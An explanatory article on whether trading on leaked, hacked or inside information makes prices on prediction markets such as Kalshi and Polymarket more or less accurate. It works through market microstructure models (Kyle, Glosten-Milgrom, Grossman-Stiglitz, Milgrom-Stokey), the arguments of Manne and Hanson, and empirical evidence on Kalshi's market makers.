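# Leaked and hacked information in prediction markets: does it improve or distort prices?

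## What is a prediction market, and how does private information reach its price?

A prediction market lets people trade on whether something will happen, such as a candidate winning an election, a central bank cutting interest rates, or a team winning a cup. People were betting on the choice of the next pope in 1503, and the University of Iowa opened one of the first electronic prediction markets for the 1988 US presidential election. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices pool knowledge scattered among many people, which no central planner could gather. Prediction markets apply this idea to forecasting. Anyone with information that the current price doesn't reflect can make money by trading on it, and their trades move the price.

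That holds for an official with a secret, a friend the official told, and a thief who read the official's email. People disagree about whether such trades make prices better or worse forecasts, and much of the disagreement is about how trades determine prices.

### From a contract to a price

People in a prediction market trade event contracts, which pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, an explainer by two business professors at North Carolina State University, mentions one on the US exchange Kalshi about whether the retailer Costco will raise the price of its hot dog combo. A trader can buy Yes or No. One Yes and one No together always pay exactly $1, so if Yes costs 30 cents, No costs about 70. The exchange collects the dollar from the two buyers and pays it to whichever of them is right. Either buyer can also sell to someone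 else at any time before resolution, which is the decision under the contract's rules on whether the event happened.

People usually read the price as a probability. In Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*, for example, a Yes contract at 40 cents means a 40% chance. The reasoning is that someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects each contract to return 40 cents on average, and so expects to gain by buying below that price or selling above it.

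No official sets the price. It comes out of an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and to sell. Suppose that the book for the Costco contract looks like this (the numbers are invented):

| Offers to sell Yes | Offers to buy Yes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 contracts at 31 cents | 1,000 contracts at 29 cents |
| 2,000 contracts at 33 cents | 2,000 contracts at 27 cents |
| 3,000 contracts at 36 cents | 3,000 contracts at 24 cents |
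| 4,000 contracts at 40 cents | 4,000 contracts at 20 cents |

The contract stands at about 30 cents, and the gap between 29 and 31 is the bid-ask spread. Many of the standing offers come from market makers, who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the spread when they buy at 29 and sell at 31. They would rather not bet on the outcome. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova 2026) reports the view of Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth College, that the institutions making markets on these platforms mostly try to hold about as much Yes as No.

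Now a trader who knows that Costco will announce the increase next week buys 6,000 Yes contracts at the best prices on offer: 1,000 at 31 cents, 2,000 at 33 and 3,000 at 36. She pays $2,050 and will collect $6,000 when Costco announces the increase, a profit of $3,950 before fees.

Her order has used up every offer below 40 cents. The other traders don't know why she bought, only that someone took 6,000 contracts at once. The market makers among them now hold a lot of No and have reason to wonder what the buyer knows. They cancel their old orders and post new ones, say to buy at 38 cents and sell at 42. Some traders notice the jump, find no news to explain it, and buy anyway, guessing that somebody knows something. The price reaches 45 cents and now reflects part of what she knows, although she has told no one. Economists call this process price discovery.

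But the price stopped well short of $1. If she was sure of the answer, she would have gained by buying more at any price below that. Perhaps she ran out of money, or the exchange limits how much one person may hold, or she feared that a larger order would attract attention. Perhaps she was not quite sure, since companies sometimes change their plans.

The people who sold to her lost the $3,950 she made. They faced adverse selection, the risk that whoever accepts your offer does so because they know more than you. A market maker would have to buy 197,500 contracts at 29 cents and sell them at 31 cents to recover that loss. Market makers can absorb such losses if enough of their other customers trade on hunches or for fun, and theories of informed trading build on this point.

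Other traders can also misread a price move. In October 2024 four accounts on Polymarket, the other large platform, had staked about $30 million on Donald Trump, and his price there was 60 cents while polls showed a close race. Polymarket later said that one French trader controlled all four accounts. He won about $85 million, but at the time people watching the price could not tell whether the buyer had private information or just a lot of money and a strong opinion.

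### How to tell whether a price was right

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a price was accurate. If an event priced at 30 cents happens, the price may still have been a good forecast, because three in ten such events should happen. Judging accuracy therefore requires many events, and there are two common measures.

A prediction market is well calibrated if, across prices, events happen about as often as their prices imply. For example, about 70% of the events priced at 70 cents happen.

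Squared error scores each forecast separately. It is the square of the difference between the price, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25. In the Costco example, the price scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 before the trade and (0.45 − 1)² ≈ 0.30 after it, so the trade improved the forecast. If the buyer had been wrong and the hot dog had stayed at its old price, the same price move would have worsened the score from 0.09 to 0.20.

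Two markets can be equally well calibrated and still differ in average squared error. Suppose 40 of 100 events happen. If every contract trades at 40 cents, the market is perfectly calibrated and its average squared error is 0.24, but its prices don't help anyone tell which 40 events will happen. Now suppose traders who know something about the events move 50 of the contracts to 70 cents and the other 50 to 10 cents, and 35 events in the first group and 5 in the second happen. The market is still perfectly calibrated, but its average squared error is 0.15 because its prices separate the likely events from the unlikely ones. Leaks could therefore improve a market considerably without changing its calibration, and a study that reports only good calibration doesn't show how much the traders knew.

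### Why 30 cents is only roughly 30%

The economist Charles Manski objected in 2006 that if traders are indifferent to risk and stake equal sums, a price of 30 cents implies only that 30% of them put the chance higher than that and 70% put it lower. Their average belief could lie anywhere between 9% and 51%. Zitzewitz and Justin Wolfers replied that the price equals the average belief, weighted by each trader's wealth, if traders have log utility, a standard model of risk aversion. How closely price matches belief therefore depends on assumptions about traders' attitudes to risk that nobody can check directly, although in practice the markets have forecast well in many fields.

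A more practical problem is that traders may not correct a price when the event is far off. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a trader who believes that a contract selling for 50 cents has a 60% chance of paying out. She expects to gain 10 cents, which is an excellent return if the event is tomorrow. If it is five years away, she would do better with a government bond, so she leaves the mispriced contract alone.

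The effect is also uneven. When Yes costs 20 cents and No costs 80, an expected gain of 2 cents is a 10% return for the buyer of Yes but only 2.5% for the buyer of No. Fewer people therefore correct a low price when it is too high than when it is too low, and prices of distant events drift toward 50 cents. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found this pattern in 1,787 markets on the defunct exchange Intrade, where prices were reasonably well calibrated close to the event but clearly biased further in advance.

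Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions, partly to counter the problem. In Maresca's simulation, which used language models as traders, interest restored about 83% of the accuracy lost over a two-year horizon. The simulated bias was small to begin with, at 0.72 percentage points compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 that Page and Clemen measured among real traders, so the simulation may understate the problem. A secret about next week is therefore worth far more to a trader than an equally good one about the next decade.

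### Five ways to know more than the market

The woman who bought 6,000 contracts could have come by her knowledge in several ways.

1. She could have analysed public facts better than other people did, by studying meat prices, Costco's accounts and what its managers have said about the hot dog over the years.
2. She could have done lawful research of her own, which produced facts the public did not have. NC State's example is the investment funds that buy satellite images of parking lots to predict the sales of large retailers.
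3. She could have had a leak, either because she works in Costco's head office and saw the memo or because someone who does told her.
4. She could have hacked the company's computers, or bought the memo from a person who had.
5. She could control the event. An executive who sets the price of the hot dog has no need to predict it.

All of these except the analysis of public facts involve private information, meaning anything relevant to the outcome that the public does not have, however the trader obtained it. People use "insider trading" to describe most of this, but the term is much narrower in US securities law. According to NC State, the offence generally requires the trader to have breached a duty of trust or confidence owed to the source of the information. The employee with the memo meets that requirement, but the owner of the satellite images does not. A hacker may not meet it either,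 even if the hack was a serious crime.

At least one trader has bet on an event he controlled. In 2026, Kalshi issued its first permanent ban to George Santos, a former member of Congress who had traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. Kalshi also fined him more than $71,000, according to The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume falls 15% in August* (2026).

In the stock market, the people with inside knowledge of a company are a fairly well-defined group. An exchange that lists contracts on hot dogs, cabinet posts and whether Taylor Swift will meet the pope has different insiders for each contract, which quickly multiplies the number of people who hold useful secrets, according to NC State's explainer. From the outside, their trades look the same as anyone else's. A large, well-timed win does not by itself show that the winner had improper information,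 since in many cases a clever reader of the news could have placed the same bet.

### Kalshi and Polymarket

Most of the relevant trading takes place on two platforms. Kalshi is a US exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees derivatives. It knows who its customers are but does not publish each customer's trading.

Polymarket, which Shayne Coplan founded in New York in 2020, runs on cryptocurrency. Its trades settle on a blockchain, a public ledger, so anyone can look up what an account bought, when and at what price. Accounts are pseudonymous, so researchers can follow an account's trades, but the ledger does not show who owns it. Kalshi does not make this kind of user data available, according to Pew Research Center.

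Polymarket's main exchange is offshore and outside the CFTC's supervision. After a settlement with the agency, the company blocked US customers from 2022 until late 2025, though Americans could get around the block with software that hid their location. Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University, estimated that US traders accounted for about 30% of the offshore exchange's volume in the year to April 2026 (The Block, *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July*, 2026). The CFTC does supervise a separate, smaller exchange, Polymarket US, which opened to all American users in May 2026.

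Both companies grew very fast. Their combined monthly volume was below $5 billion in September 2025. *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde 2026) reports $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July, the month of the football World Cup final. In August, Kalshi traded $37.2 billion and Polymarket's two exchanges traded $8.2 billion. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker 2026) reports about $142 billion for Kalshi in the third quarter. Nearly half of that was parlays, bets that pay only if several things all happen.

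These sums greatly overstate the money at risk, because each contract is usually counted at its face value of $1, whatever the buyer paid. On one Saturday in September 2026, Kalshi recorded $3.01 billion of trading. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* that long-shot parlays made up 38% of it and that their buyers had staked $4.1 million. That is about a third of a cent for each dollar counted. Open interest, the value of the contracts that people hold at a given moment, is a better guide. The Block put it at around $2 billion for the three exchanges together at the start of July and $1.2 billion at the end.

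Most trading is on sport. In the 30 days before November 20, 2026, sports contracts and combinations made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume, and finance and economics together less than 1%, according to figures that Chernikova cites. Politics has accounted for 4% of Kalshi's volume since July 2024 and 32% of Polymarket's. Radde (2026) calculates in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* that even the midterm elections drew only $2.7 billion across the two platforms, compared with $8.5 billion for the 2024 elections. Markets on a military raid or a company's next product are usually smaller still. In a thin market, a few thousand dollars can move the price a long way, as the Costco order did, and there may be few other traders to correct a mistake.

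### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about leaks and hacks in these markets often run three questions together.

One question is whether a single trade on private information moves the price toward the truth. In the Costco example it did. The trade raised the price from 30 cents to 45 cents, and the event then happened.

Another question is whether the market stays accurate once its members expect such trades. The market makers who lost $3,950 may quote a wider spread next time or stop quoting, and people who have only their own opinions about hot dogs may stop trading. The price could then be less accurate when nobody has inside information.

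The remaining question is about harm outside the market, to the company whose memo leaked, the people whose computers were hacked, or the soldiers whose operation was revealed by somebody's bet. Squared error doesn't measure this harm because it scores only the price.

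## Why might a market need traders who know something others do not?

The Costco contract rose from 30 to 45 cents because one buyer knew about the increase and wanted to make money from it. Without her, the price would have stayed at 30 cents until the company's announcement. People who argue for letting informed traders, including insiders, take part generalise from examples like hers.

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) describes the knowledge that prices pool as "dispersed bits", many of them short-lived local facts. For example, a shipper knows which steamers sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house is about to become available. These details are lost when they are added up into statistics, so they never reach a central planner. Prices can still convey them to people who need them. If a source of tin fails, the few who know about it bid for other supplies,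 the price rises, and thousands of users use less tin without learning why.

Hayek also complained that people look down on those who profit from this sort of knowledge, although the shipper who fills an empty hold is as useful as an inventor. Defenders of insider trading like this passage, but it supports only part of their case, because the shipper fills a ship while the woman who buys Yes on the hot dog only changes a price. Her trade is useful only if somebody relies on that price.

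### Why somebody has to lose

Gathering information often costs money. *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by three business law professors at Indiana University, describes a 21-year-old who flew from Cincinnati to San Francisco for a recent Super Bowl, stood outside the stadium for hours timing rehearsals of the national anthem, and reportedly made more than $50,000 by trading on its length. He would have had no reason to make the trip if the price had already reflected the anthem's length.

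In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz explained why prices can't fully reflect information that costs money to gather. Suppose a survey of Costco's suppliers costs $500 and shows whether the price of its hot dog will rise. If the market price always reflected the survey's result, anyone could learn the result from the price for free, and nobody would pay for the survey. But if nobody paid for it, the price wouldn't reflect the result and someone could profit by commissioning the survey, so neither situation can last.

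Their way out is a price that reflects only part of what the informed traders know. They call this "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". It can last because prices also move for reasons unrelated to the outcome, which economists call noise, and people watching the price cannot tell which kind of move they are seeing. In the model each trader either pays to become informed or just watches the price, and traders switch between the two until both groups do equally well after costs. The squared correlation between the price and the information for sale is then

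1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, *c* is the cost of the information, and *n* compares the uncertainty that the information removes with the uncertainty that remains. If *n* is 1 and *a* times *c* is 0.05, the result is about 0.89. Doubling the cost lowers it to 0.78. So cheaper information makes for better prices, as one would expect.

The amount of noise, or random trading, doesn't appear in the formula. More noise hides the informed traders better and raises their profits, so more people buy the information, which in the model exactly cancels the damage the extra noise does to the price.

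This argument supports rewarding the man with the stopwatch. It applies less directly to an employee who comes across a memo at work, since she would have the information whether or not she could trade on it. Her profit pays her to reveal something that already exists, and in the Costco case the company will reveal it anyway a week later. Whether the public gains much from learning a hot dog price a week early is a separate question. Grossman and Stiglitz say explicitly that they have not examined the social benefits of information.

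### Why anybody takes the other side

If informed traders profit, the people they trade with lose, and it is not obvious why those people trade at all. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions they wouldn't. Their example of a bet between two people shows how the reasoning goes. (The names here are invented.)

Anna wins $1 from Ben if an event happens and pays him $1 if it does not. The chance of the event depends on a hidden number from 1 to 5.

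| Hidden number | Chance of this number | Chance of the event, given this number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

Anna learns only which of three groups the number is in: 1–2, 3–4, or 5. Ben also learns only which group it is in, but his groups are 1, 2–3, and 4–5. Suppose the number is 3. Anna knows that it is 3 or 4 and gives the event a two-in-three chance. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3 and gives the event a one-in-three chance. Each expects to win, so they bet.

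Now suppose Anna and Ben each consider why the other is willing to bet. Ben would refuse if he knew the number was 1. So if Anna knows the number is 1 or 2 and Ben accepts, it must be 2, which is bad for her, and she should refuse. She should also refuse at 5. By the same reasoning, if Ben knows the number is 4 or 5, he should see that Anna would accept only at 4, which is bad for him, and refuse. Both would therefore accept only at 3, where the bet is a coin toss that anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will turn down.

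Milgrom and Stokey's general theorem covers traders who are already satisfied with their holdings, who agree on how to interpret evidence, and who all know that everyone else is rational (and know that the others know it, and so on). When such traders receive private information, they still don't trade, because each takes the other's willingness to trade as a sign that the deal is a bad one. Prices in the model can still move, and may even come to reflect everything that anyone knows, but nobody profits from private information, so nobody would pay for a survey to get it.

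The theorem doesn't apply to real markets because its conditions don't hold there. A farmer who sells grain futures to insure against a low price has a reason to trade even with someone better informed. So does a football fan who wants a stake in the match, or a person who overrates their own judgement. About 85% of Kalshi's volume is sport, so there seem to be many such people. It is much less clear how many of them trade in markets about hot dogs.

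### How much of a secret reaches the price

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) introduced a model that economists still use to work out how far an insider moves the price and who loses money to her. The model has three kinds of trader. One insider knows what the asset will be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the net total of all orders, and set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value given that total. Competition keeps their average profit at zero. The insider and the noise traders submit their orders at the same time, and everyone trades at one price.

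Take a contract that trades at 50 cents before the insider arrives. It will be worth $1 or nothing, so its standard deviation, the typical distance of its value from 50 cents, is 0.5. Let the noise traders' net order have a standard deviation of 1,000 contracts, which means that about two times in three it falls between 1,000 sold and 1,000 bought. Kyle derives two rules:

- insider's order = (noise ÷ value) × (true value − prior price)
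- price change per contract = ½ × (value ÷ noise)

Here "noise" and "value" stand for the two standard deviations, 1,000 contracts and $0.50. The insider knows the answer is Yes, so she buys (1,000 ÷ 0.5) × (1 − 0.50) = 1,000 contracts. Each contract in the net order raises the price by ½ × (0.5 ÷ 1,000) = $0.00025, so on average her order raises the price from 50 to 75 cents. Her expected profit is 1,000 × ($1 − $0.75) = $250.

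She could buy more, but she pays one price for her whole order, so each extra contract raises the price of all the others. With 500 contracts she would expect to pay 62.5 cents each and make $187.50. With 1,500 she would pay 87.5 cents each and make the same amount, and with 2,000 she would pay the full dollar and make nothing.

The market makers' rule is also sensible. The informed trader's typical order is as large as the typical random one, so on average half of any net order comes from her. When the net order is 1,000, the market makers therefore estimate that she bought 500. She buys 2,000 for each dollar of mispricing, so they estimate that the price is 25 cents too low and raise it by that amount.

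What happens on a given day depends on the noise traders:

| Noise traders' net order | Total order | Price | Insider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell 1,000 | 0 | 50 cents | $500 |
| None | Buy 1,000 | 75 cents | $250 |
| Buy 1,000 | Buy 2,000 | $1.00 | $0 |

The noise traders give up contracts worth $1,000 for $500 when they sell, and pay full value when they buy. Averaged over all the orders they might place, they lose $250, which is what the insider makes. In return, the price becomes more accurate, with its average squared error falling from 0.25 to 0.125. Half of the remaining error arises because the insider trades too little to move the price all the way to the contract's true value, and half comes from the noise traders' random orders.

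If the noise doubles, to a standard deviation of 2,000, the insider buys 2,000 contracts, each of which moves the price half as far as before. The average price is still 75 cents and the average squared error is still 0.125, but her profit rises to $500. The extra money from uninformed traders goes to the insider and does not make the price more accurate.

Extra noise does matter if the information costs money to obtain. Suppose someone can learn the answer only by spending $400 on research. The expected profit of $250 doesn't cover that, so nobody does the research and the price stays at 50 cents. Once the noise has a standard deviation above 1,600 contracts, the research is profitable and the average squared error halves. Losses by uninformed traders therefore pay for the research, but extra noise helps only until the research is worth doing. An insider who already has the memo needs very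 little uninformed trading because she has no research to fund.

### Where the model strains

Kyle assumed that the asset's value follows a bell curve, which has no upper limit, but an event contract can't be worth more than $1. In the example, when the answer is Yes, the noise traders buy more than 1,000 contracts about one time in six, and the formula then gives a price above $1. Back (1992), in *Insider Trading in Continuous Time*, solved a version with continuous trading for general distributions of value, so the broad picture doesn't depend on the bell curve, although the figure of exactly one half in a single round does.

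The example's result also depends on having only one round of trading. In Kyle's version with many rounds, the insider spreads out her purchases to avoid moving the price too fast, and by the end of trading the price reflects everything she knows. An insider with a week to trade may therefore improve accuracy much more than the example suggests, though one with ten minutes may not.

Two employees with the same memo would each hurry to buy before the other, which should move the price faster and leave them less profit to share. Unlike in Kyle's auction, a buyer on Kalshi or Polymarket pays each seller that seller's own price, so buying more doesn't raise the price of her earlier purchases, and she has more reason to continue. However, Kyle's insider is indifferent to risk, and someone who might lose her job over the trade probably isn't. Kyle notes that noise would make prices less accurate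 if the insider were averse to risk.

The most important assumption is that noise traders keep trading despite losing $250 each time, while market makers already allow for an insider in the prices they set. Critics of insider trading start by questioning whether people in real markets behave this way.

### Manne's defence of insider trading

Henry Manne, a law professor, argued for legalising insider trading well before these models existed, in his 1966 book *Insider Trading and the Stock Market*. *Insider Trading in a Mannean Marketplace* (Bullard, 2016) summarises his reasoning that insiders who are allowed to profit will get information into share prices sooner, and that capital will then move sooner to the companies that can use it best. Manne wrote in *Insider Trading and Property Rights in New Information* (1985) that his book had set the agenda for the debate, even among people who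 disagreed with it, but governments continued to prosecute insider trading.

Henry Manne never gave up his position on insider trading. Truth on the Market's *Henry Manne on Behavioral Finance & Insider Trading* (2006) quotes a piece in which he wanted nearly everyone, from assembly-line workers and office boys to competitors and chief executives, to trade on any new information they had. He made an exception for people barred from trading by a contract or other legal duty, and said in passing that government officials were "another story".

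Those exceptions are large. If Costco wrote a ban into its employment contracts, Manne's defence would no longer cover the woman with the memo. It also seems not to cover an official who bets on a secret decision. Manne wanted companies to be free to choose whether to have such a ban, and he did not defend leaks as such.

His argument is also weaker for event contracts than for shares. A more accurate share price helps a good company raise money, but a more accurate price on a hot dog contract directs no capital, so the whole benefit has to come from people who learn something useful from it.

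### Hanson's case, and who should pay

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, sees that benefit as the reason to have prediction markets. According to the university's *Robin D. Hanson*, he was the first to write in detail about creating and subsidising markets to get better estimates on important topics. When asked about insiders in April 2026, as Kalshi and Polymarket were tightening their rules against them, he said, "You want them trading" (Roytburg, 2026, *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*).

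Hanson explains his reason at more length in Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, a podcast from the same year. He argues that American regulators restricted insider trading in shares because they cared more about getting many people to buy shares than about accurate prices. Anyone who wants a prediction market for its forecasts cares more about accuracy than participation, so that reason for a ban does not apply. The Indiana professors agree that a market whose purpose is information should be slow to exclude people who have it, although they would still ban trading on misappropriated secrets.

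He says that, on average, half of a share price's response to a company announcement comes before the announcement, and that half of that early move is insider trading. If so, insiders account for about a quarter of the total response despite a century of rules against it. That would show that inside information reaches prices, but not that those prices are better in the long run than they would be without insiders.

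The other claim is that speculative markets forecast well. Hanson's *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (2007) lists field comparisons in which markets did at least as well as competing forecasts. Orange juice futures improved on the National Weather Service's forecasts, for instance, and election markets beat national polls. Hanson also concedes that trials inside companies had mixed results. But none of these comparisons separates insiders' trades from everyone else's, so they are better evidence for prediction markets than for insider trading.

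Hanson does not defend every trade on a secret. He thinks organisations may use contracts to protect their secrets and accepts that the law can punish theft, but he objects to a general duty on everyone to help keep those secrets. Journalists publish what organisations want to hide, and society mostly approves, so he argues, as Roytburg reports, that anyone who wants to forbid officials to bet in these markets should, for consistency, also forbid them to speak to the press. One weakness of the comparison is that a reporter's source doesn't usually make $400,000 from a leak. The comparison also doesn't justify trading by someone who broke into a computer to get the information.

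Hanson advises traders on the losing side to leave the market, citing the poker rule that if you can't spot the fool at the table, you are the fool. He expects prices to become more accurate when they leave. In Kyle's model, however, the insider's profits come entirely from these traders' losses, and if they all left, Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem would apply and trading would stop.

Hanson replies in part that a market can manage with very few traders, as long as somebody who knows something has a reason to trade. The Iowa market of 1988 had fewer than 200 traders and came within 0.2 percentage points of the popular vote. People who trade to hedge a risk will also stay, since they have something to gain besides winning the bet. His 2007 paper proposes protecting ordinary traders by making well-informed ones announce each trade in advance, perhaps by an hour. That would largely remove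 the danger of unknowingly trading with somebody who knows more. It would also remove the camouflage that makes informed trading profitable in Kyle's model, because the price could move before the insider bought anything.

Hanson's most original proposal is that the people who want a forecast should pay for it. He points out that traders who want fun or insurance currently finance the platforms, while everyone else reads the prices for free. The markets therefore cover what people like to bet on, which may not be what anyone needs to know. A hospital that wants to know whether a drug will be approved could offer money to traders who make the price more accurate.

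Hanson helped to develop a mechanism for doing this, the market scoring rule. A program trades with anyone, and the sponsor covers its losses. In the common logarithmic version, a trader who moves the price from *p* to *q* gains *b* × ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens and loses *b* × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) if it does not, where the sponsor chooses *b*. If *b* is $1,000 and the price starts at 50 cents, a trader who moves it to 75 cents gains $405 or loses $693. If she believes the chance is 75%, she expects to make about $131 by stopping there, but would expect to lose about $466 if she moved the price to 99 cents. If she is certain the event will happen, she expects to make $683 by moving it to 99 cents. So a trader does best by moving the price to match her belief, provided she can afford the stake, and no uninformed trader has to lose money for her to profit. The sponsor can't lose more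 than $693, however many people trade.

A subsidy replaces the money that uninformed traders would have lost, even on subjects that no gambler cares about. Any trader with better information can earn it, however they got that information. The hospital's $693 might go to an analyst who spent a month reading trial data or to an employee at the drug regulator who had seen the decision, and the employee would trade sooner and with more certainty.

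## How can informed trading make prices worse?

Most contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket have no sponsor like the hospital to cover anyone's losses, so an informed trader's profit comes from the people who trade with her. Those people can stop trading, and the case against informed trading is mostly that prices can get worse when they do.

### What a market maker charges for the risk

Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published a model of the bid-ask spread in 1985, the same year as Kyle's model. Kyle's market makers see a batch of orders and then set one price for all of them. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, traders arrive one at a time, and the market maker has to post buying and selling prices before she knows who the next trader will be.

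Suppose a contract trades at 50 cents, a share *m* of the arriving traders knows the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the answer is Yes, all the informed traders and half of the others buy, so the next order is a purchase with probability *m* + (1 − *m*)/2 = (1 + *m*)/2. If the answer is No, only uninformed traders buy, and the probability is (1 − *m*)/2. Because Yes and No were equally likely at first, the chance of Yes is (1 + *m*)/2 after a purchase and (1 − *m*)/2 after a sale. A market maker who wants to break even has to sell at the first price and buy at the second, so the spread equals *m*, the share of informed traders.

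| Share of traders who know the answer | Price at which she sells | Price at which she buys | Spread | Average loss of an uninformed buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5 cents | 49.5 cents | 1 cent | 1% of the stake |
| 10% | 55 cents | 45 cents | 10 cents | 9% of the stake |
| 40% | 70 cents | 30 cents | 40 cents | 29% of the stake |

The insiders' profits come entirely from the uninformed traders. In the middle row, an insider who buys at 55 cents makes 45 cents, and the nine uninformed traders who arrive for every insider lose 5 cents each.

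None of this makes the price less accurate. If 10% of traders are informed, the market maker centres her quotes on 55 cents after one purchase at that price, and on 60 after a second. If the answer is Yes, 55% of orders are purchases, and after about 100 orders the price is typically near 88 cents. With 40% informed, ten orders usually take it to about 97 cents. With 1% informed, it takes about 10,000 orders to reach 88. As long as orders keep arriving, more insiders means faster price discovery. *Informed Trading in Prediction Markets* (Delvecchio, 2026), a student thesis on Kalshi's contracts about which words a speaker will use, found that informed trading made prices more accurate and cost uninformed traders money.

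The market maker also has to guess *m*, and she may guess too high. Suppose she believes that 20% of traders are informed when none are. Three purchases in a row, which happen by chance one time in eight, then move her price from 50 to 77 cents, so fear of insiders can distort a price even when no insiders are trading. Outsiders who try to copy insiders can also distort prices, according to a 1988 study by Rozeff and Zaman cited in *Insider trading in the run-up to merger announcements* (2020).

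### When people leave

The uninformed traders in this simple version of the model keep trading however much they lose. In Glosten and Milgrom's full model, they trade only if the quoted price is worthwhile to them, and the market can shut down if insiders are too numerous or too well informed. A small example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose 100 insiders and 900 uninformed bettors would each like to trade one contract. The bettors will accept some expected loss for the fun of it, and their limits range evenly from nothing to 20 cents. At first the bid-ask spread is 10 cents, so each bettor expects to lose 5 cents, and the quarter of them with lower limits leave. The insiders stay, so their share of the traders rises from 10% to 13%, the spread widens to 13 cents, and more bettors leave. This stops when about 560 bettors remain and the spread is 15 cents, though the price still ends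 up close to the truth.

With 120 insiders instead of 100, each time some bettors leave, the spread widens enough to drive out more, until none are left. The insiders then have nobody to trade with, since each knows why another insider would want to trade. The price stays at 50 cents and no longer reflects any of what the insiders know.

In 1991, Hyun Song Shin reached a similar result for a bookmaker. His bookmaker offers worse odds to protect himself against insiders, and closes the market if there are too many of them.

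In letters to the CFTC in spring 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket US warned that uninformed participants who think insiders are profiting at their expense "widen their spreads or withdraw from the market entirely". *Insider Trading In Prediction Markets* (Samuel, Leonard and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by consultants at Cornerstone Research, quotes the letters. Both companies depend on trading volume, so they have a reason to worry about this, but they also had a reason at the time to sound strict to their regulator.

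Zitzewitz thinks that fear of insiders reduces a market's accuracy more than the insiders improve it. In the example, he is right when there are 120 insiders but wrong when there are 100, so we can't tell from the theory alone whether he is right about real markets. That depends on how many people leave them for fear of insiders.

### Why Kalshi's market makers have stayed

Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, tested the theory on 41.6 million Kalshi trades. They compared about 15,500 "single-name" markets with about 463,000 "broad-based" markets. Single-name markets concerned one person or company, such as whether a chief executive would leave, and a few people might know the answer in advance. Broad-based markets concerned things like inflation or the level of the S&P 500, which hardly anyone can know early.

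As the theory predicts, an order of a given size moved the price further in the single-name markets, and almost none of the movement reversed afterwards. That is what one would expect if the orders carried information. (Informed trading here includes good research as well as inside knowledge, because the data don't distinguish them.)

The spreads are harder to reconcile with the theory. By the formula above, a market maker at 50 cents needs a 20-cent spread to avoid losing money when 20% of traders are informed. Bartlett and O'Hara found that takers, the traders who accept a standing offer, paid on average about 3 cents more than the midpoint between the two quotes. That is a 6-cent spread, which is enough for at most 6% informed traders. On single-name markets the cost was only about a cent higher, and only when the quotes were fresh enough to measure it properly. Market makers in stocks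 did widen their spreads when hackers traded on stolen press releases.

Kalshi's market makers made 1.91 cents per contract on single-name contracts, where on these numbers they should have lost money, against 0.82 cents on broad-based ones. Their profit came from optimistic takers, who bought Yes on 61% of the single-name contracts traded, though only about a third of contracts paid out on Yes. Contracts priced in the forties paid out 37% of the time. Market makers sold to these buyers and held the position until resolution. They lost 23 cents on a losing contract and made only 16 on a winning one, but they still profited because they won 63% of the time.

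Before the February 2026 Super Bowl, Kalshi had a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend. According to the Wall Street Journal, his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity brothers traded on what they heard. The market makers lost money to early buyers of No, but other people kept buying Yes, and the market makers finished $29,274 ahead.

In January 2026, traders could bet on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on its earnings call. An executive said "Warner Brothers" instead, which didn't count under the contract's rules. Traders who had read the rules carefully bought No over the next 40 minutes, and market makers lost $85,407. These traders had no secret information, but a market maker loses the same amount whether the buyers know a secret or have just read the rules closely.

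Bartlett and O'Hara's evidence counts against the simple view that liquidity disappears when insiders arrive, but it has gaps. They had usable quotes for only about 7% of trades, ignored fees, and assumed that market makers hold their positions until the market resolves. The last assumption can be checked on Polymarket, where makers held 92% of positions in comparable markets to resolution. Liquidity may also be more fragile than market makers' profits suggest. Kalshi has said that big institutions account for only about 5% of matched bids, with the rest coming from more than 2,000 smaller market makers, some of them individuals.

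Market makers can also withdraw temporarily. Bartlett and O'Hara found that market makers in single-name markets lost money after a run of very one-sided orders, but they did not find this pattern in broad-based markets. Market makers who watch for one-sided orders can cancel their offers when they see them. If many do, the market becomes thin just when a trader has private information.

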